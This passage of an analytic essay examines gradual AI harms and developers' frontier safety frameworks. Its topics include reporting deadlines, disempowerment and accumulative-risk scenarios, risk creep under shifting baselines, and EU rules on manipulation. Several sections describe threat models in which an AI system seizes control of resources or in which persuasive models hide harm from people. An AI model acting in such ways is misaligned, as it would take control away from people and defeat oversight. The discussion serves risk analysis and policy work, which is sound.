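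Legislators also have a practical reason to base a reporting law on incidents. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York gives 72 hours. A deadline like this needs an event that somebody can discover. To cover slow harms, legislators would need a different kind of duty, such as regular study of a product's effects.

California's definition of catastrophic risk may also be slow to change. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to this one. In New York, by contrast, the office that administers the law may recommend changes to any part of it in its annual report, starting in 2028.

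### When detection takes years

The earlier formula for growth during a delay, 2^(*L*/*d*), made slow harms look manageable because it measured the delay from when somebody noticed the harm. Critics can measure it from when the harm begins. *L* then includes the time it takes to notice the harm, establish its cause and respond, and *d* is still the time the harm takes to double.

Suppose that people need three years to notice a harm, three more to establish its cause and two to agree on a response and carry it out. The total lag is eight years. If the harm doubles every year, it grows by

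2^(8/1) = 256

A harm that affected 1,000 people at the start would affect 256,000 after eight doublings, by the time the response took effect. A harm that doubles every five days grows that much in 40 days. A slower harm can grow just as much before the response takes effect if detection and response are slower in the same proportion.

The formula also shows when the fourth premise is true. If a harm starts at size *s* and becomes irreversible at size *R*, people have

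*d* × log₂(*R*/*s*)

before it is too late. With yearly doubling and a point of no return at 100 times the starting size, they have about 6.6 years, so an eight-year lag is too long. If researchers studied users from the day of release and eliminated the three years before anyone noticed, the lag would fall to five years. The harm would then grow 32-fold, and the response would arrive in time.

Mowshowitz argues, in effect, that the lag *L* is not fixed. If a persuasive model convinces people that nothing is wrong, *L* grows with the harm, and the formula underestimates the damage.

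All these figures are illustrative, and few harms could keep doubling for eight years. A harm that already affects 1% of a population would reach everyone in fewer than seven doublings. A harm can grow 256-fold only if it starts in less than 0.4% of the population, where it would be hardest to detect. Growth also doesn't make a harm permanent. If people could still repair the damage at 256 times its original size, the delay would have done much more damage, but the fourth premise would be false.

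## Gradual harms as a path to existential catastrophe

The critics' most ambitious claim is that slow harms can be as grave as sudden ones. Developers prioritize testing for a pandemic weapon over testing for a loss of skill partly because the weapon would act faster, but also because it could do far more damage. If a slow harm could also end in permanent catastrophe, its slowness would be the main reason left for testing for it later.

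Li and colleagues' idea of trajectory neglect concerns harms that assessors overlook, and they accept that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. Other researchers have tried to explain how this could happen. A slow harm might make another disaster more likely, leave a society too weak to survive a shock, or permanently remove people's power to steer their institutions.

### Risk factors

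In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

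Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could already be a risk factor, without becoming as capable as people. They describe several pathways, including arms races between states. One runs from social media to pandemics:

1. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they design recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, to hold people's attention.
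2. The systems favour posts that provoke strong emotions such as anger, and posts that match a user's existing views.
3. Users become more polarised and false claims spread more easily. Propagandists exploit this, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in 2016 when it used Facebook's feed to build large groups of like-minded users and prime them for disinformation.
4. Politicians become less willing to compromise, and people lose trust in political institutions.
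5. When a dangerous pandemic begins, governments struggle to agree on measures, and fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
6. The disease spreads further than it would have done in a more trusting society, which raises the chance of an existential catastrophe.

AI acts early in this pathway, and the disease itself may have nothing to do with AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite misinformation about COVID-19 as evidence for the later steps. False claims did circulate widely during that pandemic, but it did not come close to ending civilisation, so the last step remains conjecture.

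They present the whole account as a hypothesis and mostly set aside AI's benefits, which could include help in responding to disasters. They therefore give reasons to think AI could raise existential risk in some ways, but don't try to establish whether it raises the overall risk.

A risk factor can also become an existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance raises the chance of a repressive government that nobody could ever remove. Such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if no other disaster followed.

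### Erosion followed by a trigger

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out catastrophes that build up gradually. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an AI system far more capable than people pursues a harmful goal, gains control of resources such as factories and power grids, and uses each gain to make the next one easier. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until a trigger causes a permanent collapse.

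Kasirzadeh bases the argument on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part can spread and grow, as when one power station's failure cascades through the grid. Feedback can also keep a problem going. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. Because the economy, politics and the military depend on one another, damage in one can add to damage in the others. Beyond some threshold, a modest shock may cause an abrupt collapse.

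Lower resilience matters partly because small shocks are more common than large ones. A society that can survive only minor crises will meet a fatal one much sooner than a robust society will.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure.

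Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments preoccupied with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis behind it. The scenario only partly supports critics of developers' testing, because its trigger is a large cyberattack, which developers already test for, and its background includes terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Better tests for fast harms could prevent this version of the catastrophe. They would help less if society had become so fragile that a financial crash or a natural disaster could trigger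 the catastrophe too.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread around the world, but a permanent collapse would also require recovery to fail everywhere, and the pandemic provides no evidence of that.

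### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed human work and thought to function, which has limited how far they can disregard people's interests. If AI can replace people in most roles, that limit weakens.

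| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. | People lose wages, and with them much of their influence over what firms produce, unless governments redistribute income. |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. | Governments tax AI profits and use AI for administration, surveillance and force. |
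| Culture | Ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on. Communities with ruinous practices tend to lose out to others. | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people, without depending on healthy human communities. |

Kulveit and colleagues cite governments that rely on oil revenue as evidence about the state. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison supports only part of the argument, since oil states still need human officials and soldiers, while an AI-powered state might need far fewer of either.

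People might see this coming and still fail to stop it. A company that insisted on human decisions could lose business to a faster competitor that let AI decide, and a country that limited AI could fall behind its rivals. Expectations might speed up the change. If workers and firms believed AI would soon take over a task, they would have less reason to invest in training people to do it, which would make automation even more attractive.

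Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one system to correct another can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they lose political leverage because they depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. If the government later cut the payments, people could not threaten to withhold work or taxes.

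People could end up in "relative disempowerment", where they may be richer than today but have little say over how society develops. In "absolute disempowerment", the other possible outcome, they may struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems outbid them or markets stop meeting human needs. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe and think it could lead to extinction.

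People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what a company or government asked. A developer could therefore test a model, find that it followed instructions perfectly, and still release a product that contributed to that loss.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Economic indicators include the shares of GDP going to labour and, as a separate category, to AI, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, researchers could track how much widely consumed content is made by people, and how common and deep relationships with AI systems are. Political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law.

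Most of these proposed measurements would be hard to interpret on their own. Laws, for example, can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. A manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would appear in company records as a human decision-maker.

Economic indicators could give false reassurance. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Economic growth could also mislead, because the economy might expand while people's influence over it declined. This weakens the argument that slow harms give plenty of warning, although the wage result comes from a model that assumes AI will eventually do every task.

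*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 2024 study of online freelancing by Demirci and colleagues, which found that weekly job posts for writing and software work fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, compared with posts for work that is harder to automate. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image-generating AI appeared. These figures suggest that clients replaced some human work quickly. They do not show whether the freelancers found other jobs, or whether workers as a group lost influence over the economy or the state.

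Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and where the point of no return lies. Without an estimate of that point, nobody can calculate how long people have to act.

### How speculative the pathways are

Long causal stories can seem more likely than they are. If a pathway has six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 12% chance. The real probabilities may be much lower, and nobody has measured them for the pathways described here.

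Supporters can reply that this calculation covers only one of many routes that could lead to the same outcome. They can add that a risk factor matters even if it raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, because the loss would be so great. Both replies are sound, but neither establishes how large the risk is.

Estimates so far rest on personal judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. If he is right, the process could take only a few years, and waiting for long-term studies would be dangerous. But he was making a forecast about technology that did not yet exist.

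Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but no similar calculation can settle whether institutions would abandon people they no longer needed. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring for signs of declining resilience and building better models, which seems reasonable while the evidence is so limited.

### Could aligned AI protect people's interests?

If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what their users want, people might use them to protect their influence. An AI representative could read every proposed law, negotiate with companies and warn its user about a loss of rights. People might also ask these systems how to work together against the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

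Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates of this kind, because delegates might keep up with institutions that move too fast for people. But they argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough. A company's AI could faithfully pursue profit while a citizen's AI faithfully argued against the result. The outcome would still depend on whether the company or the citizen had more money, computing power and legal authority.

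Good representation would therefore help most if people obtained it while they still had votes, wages and other means of influencing institutions. The objection describes a plausible way to prevent gradual disempowerment, but prevention would not be automatic.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as too passive. He argues that they model feedback that worsens risks but leave out feedback that restrains them, such as protest, regulation and changing attitudes. In the early nineteenth century, English workers destroyed textile and threshing machines that threatened their livelihoods. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals who lose work to AI to be better able to organise than many earlier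 workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that AI will affect every country in the same way. The European Union's tradition of regulation and social security may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control how companies deploy AI. Warnings about disempowerment might themselves provoke enough opposition to change the course of AI development before the predicted loss of control happens. He calls an upheaval caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

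This is a serious objection to any forecast of uninterrupted decline, but Jedlička overstates what the two accounts omit. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens do resist in her surveillance example. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and argue that AI could make them less effective. A strike has less force when an employer can replace the strikers with software, and soldiers cannot refuse to fire on a crowd if machines have taken their place.

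The historical record is hard to apply because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that could do nearly all cognitive work. Jedlička himself warns against assuming that societies will correct course simply because they have often done so before, and he notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

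Differences between countries might not provide lasting protection either. If countries that kept people in charge became poorer and weaker than others, the most powerful states could be those whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider international coordination necessary. Jedlička's alternative to a smooth decline includes violent conflict and abrupt reversals, so his criticism is a reason to think the gradual scenarios are less predictable, but not that the future is safe.

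### Policy and model tests

Even if slow harms can contribute to catastrophe, testing models may be a poor way to prevent them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one pathway in which widespread use of AI puts people out of work until they cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would happen after deployment, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A pre-release test could show that a model can do an accountant's job, but not whether unemployed accountants would receive an income.

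Kulveit and colleagues largely agree, since their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, legal requirements for human oversight and stronger democratic institutions. But they also want tests of how well frontier models can influence people emotionally, write persuasively and create new ideologies, and monitoring of how deployed systems affect their users. Policymakers would need this information to decide when to act.

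The right priority for testing depends partly on whether a slow harm is a risk factor or a catastrophe in itself. For a risk factor, suppose *p* is the probability that a dangerous event occurs and *q* is the probability that society then fails to prevent it from becoming a catastrophe. The risk from that event is

*p* × *q*

If an engineered pandemic had a 10% chance of occurring and the response to it had a 5% chance of failing (both figures are invented), the risk of both happening would be 0.5%. If polarisation raised the chance of a failed response to 8%, that risk would rise to 0.8%. Testing AI models for weapons capabilities mainly helps to reduce the chance of a pandemic, while efforts to preserve trust and competent institutions reduce the chance that the response fails.

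Cutting the probability of a pandemic by one percentage point reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points if *q* is 5% and by 0.08 if *q* is 8%. A decline in resilience therefore makes weapons tests more valuable, so slow risk factors are no reason to give those tests lower priority.

Risk factors still deserve study because they can affect many dangers at once. If distrust raised *q* by 60% for every major hazard, it would raise the combined risk by about 60%, provided the hazards were rare and separate. Preventing one hazard could not offset that increase unless that hazard accounted for a large part of the total. But any one model may contribute very little to overall distrust. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's social media pathway, the harm comes mainly from recommender systems, which safety frameworks for frontier models do not cover. Research and monitoring after release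 would suit such a harm better than a threshold that could block one model.

The case for including gradual disempowerment on developers' lists is stronger because, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, its outcome would be permanent and so could meet OpenAI's timing condition. The severity condition would be harder to apply, because absolute disempowerment could kill enormous numbers of people, but relative disempowerment might come with rapid economic growth and few deaths.

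Developers could still test for abilities that make disempowerment possible, just as Meta tests for an early step towards loss of control. For example, they could test whether a model can run a business function for months without human help. A high score would show that a company could replace the people doing that work, but not that it would, or that those people would lose political influence.

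Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring accumulative risks through a network of bodies that would each watch a different sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. She would combine this network with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Developers could then reserve their strictest release tests for sudden catastrophes while giving the monitoring bodies evidence about how people use their models.

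## Small steps, successive models and creeping thresholds

People who test or monitor AI models have to choose what to compare each new model with. If they always choose the previous model, a long run of acceptable changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted all at once. Philosophers have studied this problem closely since the 1980s, mostly through invented cases about pain.

### Harms that no single act seems to cause

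In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes, but after a thousand turns the pain is severe. In a second version, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

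Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, provided the person knows that enough others are acting the same way.

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) involves only one person, a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never move down. Each week the offer looks good, since he gains money and feels no worse. By the end he is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

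The man prefers each setting to the one below it, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He therefore cannot work out where to stop by comparing neighbouring settings. Quinn allows him to try the other settings each week before he decides. Quinn advises him to use this knowledge to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look like an improvement when he gets there.

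In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg calls pollution an accumulative harm, because the exhaust from one car hurts nobody but the exhaust from enough cars harms people. A legislature cannot sensibly ban all driving, and it cannot pick out the one car that made the air dangerous. It has to decide how much pollution to tolerate in total and then share out permission to pollute. On this view, whether one factory's emissions are wrongful depends partly on the scheme that divides up the total.

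### Whether some step must make a difference

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that the harmless torturers are not harmless. Suppose someone asks a victim how he feels after each turn of the switch. He says he is fine at the start and in agony at the end, so his answer must change at some turn, and that turn made a difference he could perceive. A torturer does not know whether he will cause that change, so he takes a small chance of causing a noticeable harm, which can be as bad on average as causing a small harm for certain.

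Kagan makes the same argument about shopping. If a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. On average, then, each chicken bought still leads the butcher to order one more.

Julia Nefsky denies that this solves the problem. In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), she argues that the victim's answer might change even when the sensation has not, because words such as "painful" have no sharp boundary. A threshold also does not guarantee that every contribution carries a meaningful risk. If a person has good reason to believe that the total is far from the threshold, the expected harm of one more contribution could be close to zero.

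Some slow harms from AI fit Kagan's account better than others. If 100 million people use a chatbot and the share who become harmfully dependent on it rises from 2% to 2.06%, 60,000 more people become dependent. The change in the rate is small, but each of those people suffers the full harm of dependence. The erosion of shared knowledge is closer to the case Nefsky defends, since it may be impossible to name anyone whom one more model made worse off.

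### One developer's releases and many developers' products

Quinn's puzzle fits a single developer that releases one model after another. The developer gains something at each step, and each new model looks little worse than the last. But the man in the puzzle feels the pain himself, whereas a developer collects the revenue while its users bear most of the harm. He can also try the higher settings before he reaches them, but nobody can try out a society that has used AI heavily for ten years. Unlike the man, who cannot turn down the dial, a developer can sometimes withdraw a model, although this would not restore skills that users had already lost.

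Parfit's example of the torturers applies to many developers acting at once, because each company can truthfully say that the total harm would be much the same without its own product. A single developer can choose a stopping point and keep to it, but a group of rivals needs something like Feinberg's shared limit.

The two puzzles can also combine. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each slightly riskier than the other company's latest. Neither company takes a large step beyond what is already on the market, but the risk rises as steadily as if one company had made every release.

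### Risk creep and the choice of baseline

The Frontier Model Forum describes a pattern it calls risk creep, in which no single model adds enough risk to count as "net new", but the increases compound over successive models. The Forum adds that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a dangerous model.

Developers can avoid this by comparing all later models against a fixed baseline, a reference point set at one date. In June 2025, the Forum described how its members handled the choice of baseline.

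| Developer | Comparison or condition in its framework, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline when first assessing a model's risk without safeguards. It could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for its biological threshold. It could adjust the safeguards it required if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection. |
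| Google | Its adoption of some protocols could depend on whether others adopted them. It could lower security levels for a model not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had caused no severe harm. |
| Meta | Outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not already make possible. |
| Microsoft | The help a model gave beyond currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. |
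| Amazon | "Material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used baselines that rise as other models improve. Anthropic and OpenAI judged a model's capabilities against a baseline fixed at a particular date, but let rivals' conduct affect how strong their safeguards had to be. The required safeguards can therefore weaken even when the capability baseline is fixed.

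OpenAI's provision is the more detailed of the two. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it meets three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
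- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI introduced this provision, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions make the exception narrower than that, but they would not necessarily prevent risk creep, because OpenAI would judge each adjustment separately. Ten adjustments could each fall short of a "meaningful" increase in risk but add up to one. The promise to remain more careful than the other developer also makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on what a less careful company does.

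*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It warns that if companies measure risk against their competitors, their standards could all weaken together. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have little to measure any weakening against.

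### Which updates get a full test

Small steps can also escape notice if a developer tests only models that seem much stronger than the last. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic guarded against this by comparing each new model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, which was not necessarily the last one released. The policy required a new assessment once "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated.

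Suppose three successive models each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6. Each increase would be well below fourfold, but the third model would have about 4.1 times the effective compute of the last assessed model, which would trigger the test. If Anthropic could not then show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release externally, but it tests an incremental update only if the increase in capability is unexpectedly significant. Several modest updates in a row could therefore go without a full test, but the next frontier model would face the same fixed thresholds, so its test should reveal the accumulated gain.

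### What still stands in late 2026

Anthropic has kept part of its fixed baseline. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, concerns new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so an improvement made in 2025 still counts in 2026.

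Anthropic also compares the pace of AI progress with the fastest sustained pace it observed without significant help from AI. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses 2024 as its reference year for AI self-improvement. If either company compared each year only with the previous year, AI could speed up research a little every year without ever seeming to cause a dramatic acceleration.

But Anthropic has changed its wider approach. Its earlier policies committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it believes pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. It may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' systems already pose.

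Anthropic places conditions on that argument. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good its continued development would do, and how it has tried to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these regular reports assess overall risk as well as marginal risk. A reader could therefore see the total rising even if Anthropic's own share stayed small.

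TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that some observers fear the more flexible policy will let risk grow gradually, with no single point that triggers a warning. Anthropic replies that sharp thresholds had not given clear warnings either. Its models had come close to some of them, and the available biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

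OpenAI's position is less settled, because it is rewriting its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it applied the framework's Critical threshold to Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The framework OpenAI was applying in August therefore included the 2021 baseline and the marginal-risk provision, but the rewrite could change either.

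All these baselines concern weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. Neither company has set one for a slow harm such as dependence on a chatbot, so the following example is hypothetical.

### Twenty-four acceptable releases

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are harmfully dependent on it, meaning they keep using it in ways that damage their work or relationships. Each new model raises this rate by 3% of its previous value. The developer compares each model only with its predecessor and rejects any that raises the rate by more than 5%.

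After *n* releases, the rate is

2% × 1.03^*n*

No model ever fails, because each model's rate is only 3% higher than the previous model's, and the rule allows an increase of up to 5%. Yet after 24 releases the rate has slightly more than doubled. A second rule, which rejects any model whose rate is more than 50% above the original 2%, would reject the 14th release.

| Release | Dependence rate | Rise since previous model | Rise since the start | Limit of 5% on each step | Limit of 50% in total |
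|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06% | 3% | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 2.32% | 3% | 16% | Pass | Pass |
| 10 | 2.69% | 3% | 34% | Pass | Pass |
| 13 | 2.94% | 3% | 47% | Pass | Pass |
| 14 | 3.03% | 3% | 51% | Pass | Fail |
| 24 | 4.07% | 3% | 103% | Pass | Would fail |

With 100 million users, the number of dependent people would grow from 2 million to about 4.1 million by the 24th release, which would take two years at one release a month. This would happen even if the developer applied its rule honestly and correctly every time.

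A tighter limit on each step would not solve the problem. A limit of 2% would stop these models, but a developer whose models each added 1.9% could still double the rate in 37 releases. Only a limit on the total, or a rule that the rate may not rise at all, would cap it. Environmental rules against splitting a large project into small ones to avoid assessment use the same reasoning, as do some proposals for cumulative limits on harm from AI.

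A fixed baseline also makes the harm easier to measure. Researchers would need about 870,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.06% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 3,800 per group to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. A study of ordinary size would therefore find no clear difference between any two successive models, even if it could easily detect the difference between the original and the 14th.

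The 14th model fails because of its place in the sequence, although it is no worse a step than any of the 13 before it. The developer could respond by keeping the 13th model in service while it changed whatever was causing dependence. But dependence appears only with use, so the developer would first have to run a long trial or study users after a limited release.

### Objections to a fixed baseline

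With a fixed baseline, a developer can blame a model for changes that the model did not cause. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the example, people might become more dependent on chatbots partly because they were becoming lonelier. If loneliness alone raised the rate by 1% between releases, each model would be adding only about 2%, and the models' contribution would not pass 50% until the 21st release. The rule would therefore have stopped the developer seven releases too early.

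The developer could reduce this error by comparing its users with similar people who do not use the product, rather than with users in the starting year. Weapons baselines already work somewhat like this, because researchers can restrict a control group to older tools during an experiment. Maintaining that restriction for several years would be difficult, and even people who avoided chatbots would live among colleagues and teachers who used them.

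A fixed baseline also doesn't isolate the risk that a single model adds. Once many companies offer a dangerous ability, one more model with that ability may add little danger, even though it goes far beyond the tools of 2021. Withholding it would then greatly disadvantage its developer while improving safety only slightly. This is a good reason to report marginal risk alongside total risk, but not in place of it, because every company in the market could make the same argument at once.

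Another objection is that a voluntary limit binds only careful developers. The Forum warns that a fixed standard could hold back a company whose rivals accept weaker safeguards, and that the company might be unable to maintain that standard without industry-wide rules. In the example, one company could achieve little alone. Suppose ten developers with 10 million users each follow the same path, and one stops after its 13th release. By the time the others reach their 24th, the combined rate has risen by about 98% instead of 103%. If the careful developer's users left for newer products, the reduction would be even smaller.

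But if they stayed, about 113,000 fewer people would be dependent, and Kagan could say that one company's restraint made all the difference for those people. The objection is therefore a strong argument for a shared limit, but a weaker argument that a single developer's restraint is pointless. Restraint would achieve less against a harm that depends on the industry's total, because the other nine developers might cross the threshold anyway.

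Critics can also ask why the limit should be 50% rather than 45% or 55%, or why a baseline should date from 2023 rather than 2021. No fact about dependence makes 50% the correct figure. The rate is 2.94% before the 14th release and 3.03% after it, and it would be hard to argue that only the first is tolerable.

Quinn's puzzle suggests that a rule may need a line even where no single step matters. The man with the device has no special reason to stop at setting 200 rather than 201, but he has an excellent reason to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, and he will not do so unless he picks a setting. Speed limits work the same way, since 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than 50. A developer has to justify only the range in which it draws the line. It can do this by weighing the total harm at that level against the total benefit of the models, which a comparison between neighbouring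 models never requires.

However, a line chosen partly by convention is easy to move, and a developer can also move it in small steps. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, because a company learns more about a risk as it tests for it. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. For example, xAI promised in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show them unredacted versions of its publications. The researchers caution that a change in a public document may not reflect a change in practice.

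Quinn's man would gain nothing by choosing to stop at setting 200 if, once there, he could move to 201 for the same reason he had moved to 200. Similarly, a developer needs a better reason for raising a limit than the small size of the next increase, such as new evidence that the harm is milder than expected. The developer could also report how its latest model would have fared under the original limit, so that a series of small revisions is visible.

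## The reply that slow harms belong to other safeguards

On a middle view, slow harms matter, but developers are right to leave most of them out of pre-release tests. Proponents would address these harms through other safeguards: rules on how people may use a product, monitoring after release, long-term research and public policy.

Medicine divides the work in a similar way. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on a limited number of patients, mostly to see whether it works and whether it causes serious harm soon after treatment. Rare or delayed side effects may appear only once many more people take it, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients. Few people would say that drug trials neglect long-term harm just because they end before it appears.

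The same division has advantages for AI. People become dependent on a chatbot by using it, so most of the evidence appears only after release. The developer can then often respond without withdrawing the model, for example by changing how it answers lonely users. A government can also deal with schools, employers and rival products that contribute to the problem, which no single company can do. The list of risks that can block a release also stays short, as its defenders want.

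But drug regulators can order a medicine off the market. The reply works for AI only if someone monitors each gradual harm and has the power to act on what they find.

### Manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and a few months later a related risk came under European law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts had drafted. Companies can sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

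The Code's safety chapter names four risks that developers of these models must assess if they sign it: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to influence that builds over several exchanges and that people cannot reasonably detect. This makes the definition closer to slow manipulation than OpenAI's 2023 levels, which rated a piece of content or a conversation.

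In April 2025, Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation but leaves them to judge whether other risks, such as those to public mental health, are systemic.

To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on a model. The Code also lists features that strengthen the case but are not required.

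| Feature | Meaning in the Code | What it means for a slow harm |
|---|---|---|
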